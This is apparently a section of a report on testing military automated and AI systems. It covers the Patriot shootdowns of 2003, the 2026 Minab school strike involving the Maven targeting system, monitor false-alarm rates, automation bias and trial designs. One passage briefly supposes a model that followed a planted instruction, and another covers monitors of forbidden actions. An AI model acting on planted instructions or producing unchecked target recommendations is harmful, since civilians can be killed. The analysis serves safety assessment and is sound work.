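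When forbidden actions are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong, as the earlier formula for the share of alarms that are right shows. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of forbidden actions and 1% of innocent ones, and one request in 10,000 leads to a forbidden action. In a million requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 forbidden actions and about 10,000 innocent requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. GenAI.mil handled tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, so a monitor like this would need a second, more precise check before anyone acted on its flags.

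These tools may be more useful after something has gone wrong. Lindsey reports that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If the air force's model listed an ambulance as a launcher, an investigator could look for signs that it had misread the report, followed a planted instruction or invented a detail to fill a gap. The investigator would still need to check the answer by experiment, for example by removing the suspected sentence and running the case again. If the mistake disappeared, testers would know what to vary in the next set of trials.

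The buyer needs access to the model's internals to carry out any of these inspections. A test harness that connects to every vendor's model in the same way would probably give access only to inputs and outputs. If the maker does the inspection instead, its findings are first-party evidence. The air force could require access in its contract and bring in outside specialists, or use a model with public parameters for its most dangerous tasks, even if that model scores somewhat lower on general tests.

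## Two failures in use: Patriot in 2003 and the Minab school strike in 2026

Inspecting a model may show why it gave a wrong answer, but some of the worst mistakes in war have causes outside the software. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Both times, military staff relied heavily on automated systems already in service. Official inquiries and press reports have since named causes, and we can consider which of them an assessment before deployment could have caught.

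### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer and missile launchers. The computer tracks objects in the air and classifies them by their flight path and other features. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot was automated, but people wrote its rules, so it was not a learned system. It is relevant to learned systems because its crews had a similar job to someone supervising a neural network. They saw a label on a screen and had to decide quickly whether to believe it. Patriot's assessors had an advantage over assessors of learned systems because they could read the rules.

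On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

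Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have prevented the mistake. The battery sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies in code. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted code, was working, but the Tornado didn't reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's set had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked that the set worked before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about other aircraft in the area.

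The crew had about one minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on spotting false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a decision time of less than ten seconds for the same incident. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so its one-minute figure is probably the better guide to how long the crew had.

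After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how that precaution failed. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Standby mode was a new safeguard, and the officer either didn't know or didn't remember how it interacted with automatic mode.

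The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a low error rate, one in 20,500, but two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. This is the same base-rate effect as in the missile-battery recogniser's alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in 20,500, testers would have needed about 61,000 independent friendly flights without a mistake. No peacetime trial could provide that many, so testers would have had to look for dangerous combinations,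 such as an aircraft with a broken IFF set descending towards a battery that has lost contact with headquarters.

### What the Army already knew

Testers had found some of the problems before the war. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns at an Army general's request, reported that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and operators did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that crews could compensate for the errors, but never tested this. The Defense Science Board adds that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises, and that its members were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

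The Army had also changed how it used the system. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot worked lower down, in much more crowded airspace, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army advised against using automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army came to rely on that mode after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, while reducing crews' training and experience. These changes created a new operational design domain (ODD) with a different kind of operator, and should have led to a new assessment of the crew and the software together.

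Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has a personal stake in the view that the accidents were predictable. But the two official inquiries support much of his account. The British board listed training and firing doctrine among the contributory factors, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control.

The Army changed its training and added more checks on firing decisions. But in 2006 trials of new Patriot software, similar shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent," Hawley writes. The request to release the software mostly left out these human problems. Testers had treated soldiers' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover, although operators new to a system often don't know what they are missing.

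### The strike on the school in Minab

Several facts about the Minab strike do not depend on unnamed officials. The strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while other reports put the number of children at 123 or more. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the neighbouring military base by 2017, and that the school had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018.

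The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports. One person familiar with the investigation said the general submitted the findings in April. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

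In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military. The mission's report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

The explanation of how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report, draws on people involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Later articles in the Indian press, such as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, repeat Bloomberg's account, so they don't confirm it independently. The officials describe an accumulation of small failures:

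- The main targeting database still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.
- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to that database.
- The order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to check targets.
- Some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
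- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and nobody from them reviewed the site.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) adds that others reviewed the building several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the satellite evidence, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the images were older than that or someone failed to recognise what they showed, and the two mistakes would need different remedies.

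### What Maven did

Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources to help commanders choose targets and run operations. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the officials, staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The school, still recorded as a Revolutionary Guard site, was among the possible targets entered into Maven, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

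None of these reports alleges that a learned model misclassified an image of the school as a military building. On the public evidence, Maven processed a false record that people had failed to correct. It is also unclear how much Maven's AI, as opposed to its ordinary software, contributed to the recommendation.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The spokesperson also said there is no evidence that the software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. It is not known why Central Command's staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence.

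Palantir's statement could be true and the system could still have been unsafe to use in this way. If the specification didn't require Maven to check the age of its data, the software conformed to it. The staff's mistaken belief was still a danger. An assessor could have discovered it easily by asking the staff what they thought the software checked and comparing their answers with the specification.

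Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works without a count of the errors it misses.

### Which causes a software test would reveal

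The causes of both failures fall into five groups. The Minab column relies on the officials' account, which the Pentagon has not confirmed.

| Kind of cause | Patriot | Minab | Would a test of the software alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | Criteria that were too broad | None established | Yes, if testers tried a friendly aircraft that descended without replying to IFF |
| Component fault | A false track from radar interference | None established | Only if testers simulated the interference |
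| Component fault | A broken IFF set on the Tornado | None established | No |
| Integration | Weak links to headquarters, and a launcher order that led to automatic fire | An analyst's note in a tool that didn't feed the targeting database | No |
| Stale or missing data | Mode 1 codes that nobody had loaded | A record that still called the school a military site | No, unless testers planted bad data and the specification required a warning |
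| Operator behaviour | Crews who had learned to trust the system | Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence | No |
| Tempo | About a minute to decide | Hours of work reduced to minutes | No |

The cuts to the civilian-harm teams removed a possible safeguard. Reviews by these teams were not mandatory but had become routine. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. Any approval of Maven that relied on these reviews should have lapsed when they stopped.

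A trial of the whole process could have found more than a software test. For Minab, testers could have chosen former military sites that had become schools or clinics, left the old records in the database, and asked a normal planning staff to prepare a target list at wartime speed. They could then have counted how many of these sites reached the final list. For Patriot, they could have cut a battery's link to headquarters and flown a friendly aircraft towards it with its IFF switched off. Someone would have had to think of each failure in advance, but the Army already knew that IFF failed often, and the analyst's note shows that at least one person had noticed an outdated record.

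### Automation bias

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Hawley considers it a main cause of the Patriot shootdowns, but his evidence is a case study that can't separate bias from obedience, since the crew that shot down the Tornado was also following its training and rules.

Experiments can separate them better. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

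Students in a laboratory have little training and nobody's life depends on them, so these rates may not apply to military crews. But the experiment distinguishes two errors, both relevant here. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong label. In the Minab strike, if the officials are right, staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. A trial that measures only how often people reject false alarms would miss the second error.

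The size of the effect could also greatly change an assessment. Earlier, the air force assumed that its analysts accept one in ten of the recogniser's wrong alarms, which gave a combined error rate of one ambulance in 10,000. If they accepted 65%, the rate would be about one in 1,500. To show with 95% confidence that analysts accept no more than 10%, testers would need to see them reject 29 out of 29 independent wrong alarms. Testers should spread these alarms among many analysts and hide them in ordinary work, because people who expect a test are more careful.

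The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably. He thinks they are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. He also thinks a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Training on difficult cases would help, but only trials can show how many mistakes a human check catches.

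### A fair comparison with people

Defenders of these systems can reply that people make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021 American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed 10 civilians in a drone strike. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that no AI was involved and that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

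The reply is partly persuasive, especially for Minab. Human analysts wrote the false record and repeatedly failed to correct it. A staff using the same database without Maven could have chosen the same school. A slower process would have given people more time to notice the mistake, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they would have noticed it.

The Vincennes is a weaker example of unaided human judgement. Hawley lists it among earlier accidents that should have warned Patriot's developers about people supervising complex systems, and *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automated air defence, covers it alongside the Patriot shootdowns. Famous accidents can't settle the question, because a comparison requires the number of decisions as well as the number of mistakes, and there seems to be no good public error rate for either kind of targeting.

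For Patriot, a fair comparison would run the same simulated attacks in automatic mode and in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot. Testers would count the friendly aircraft lost and the missiles that got through in each mode. Removing automation could easily kill more people than it saved, because Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for direct human control.

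For target selection, testers could give three groups the same old database, which would include sites that had become civilian. The first group would work without Maven, the second would use Maven with the same amount of time, and the third would use Maven at wartime speed. If the second group approved more civilian sites than the first, the likely cause would be the software or people's trust in it. If the third group did worse than the second, speed would be the cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of civilian sites approved, testers would need about 80 independent decisions on such sites in each group. They should also count the military targets that each group missed, because a group could avoid approving civilian sites by rejecting every site.

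Armed forces could also learn more from real strikes. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past mistakes often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can make such errors happen faster. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, an armed force can't measure the error rate of its people or its software, so it can't show that either is safer.
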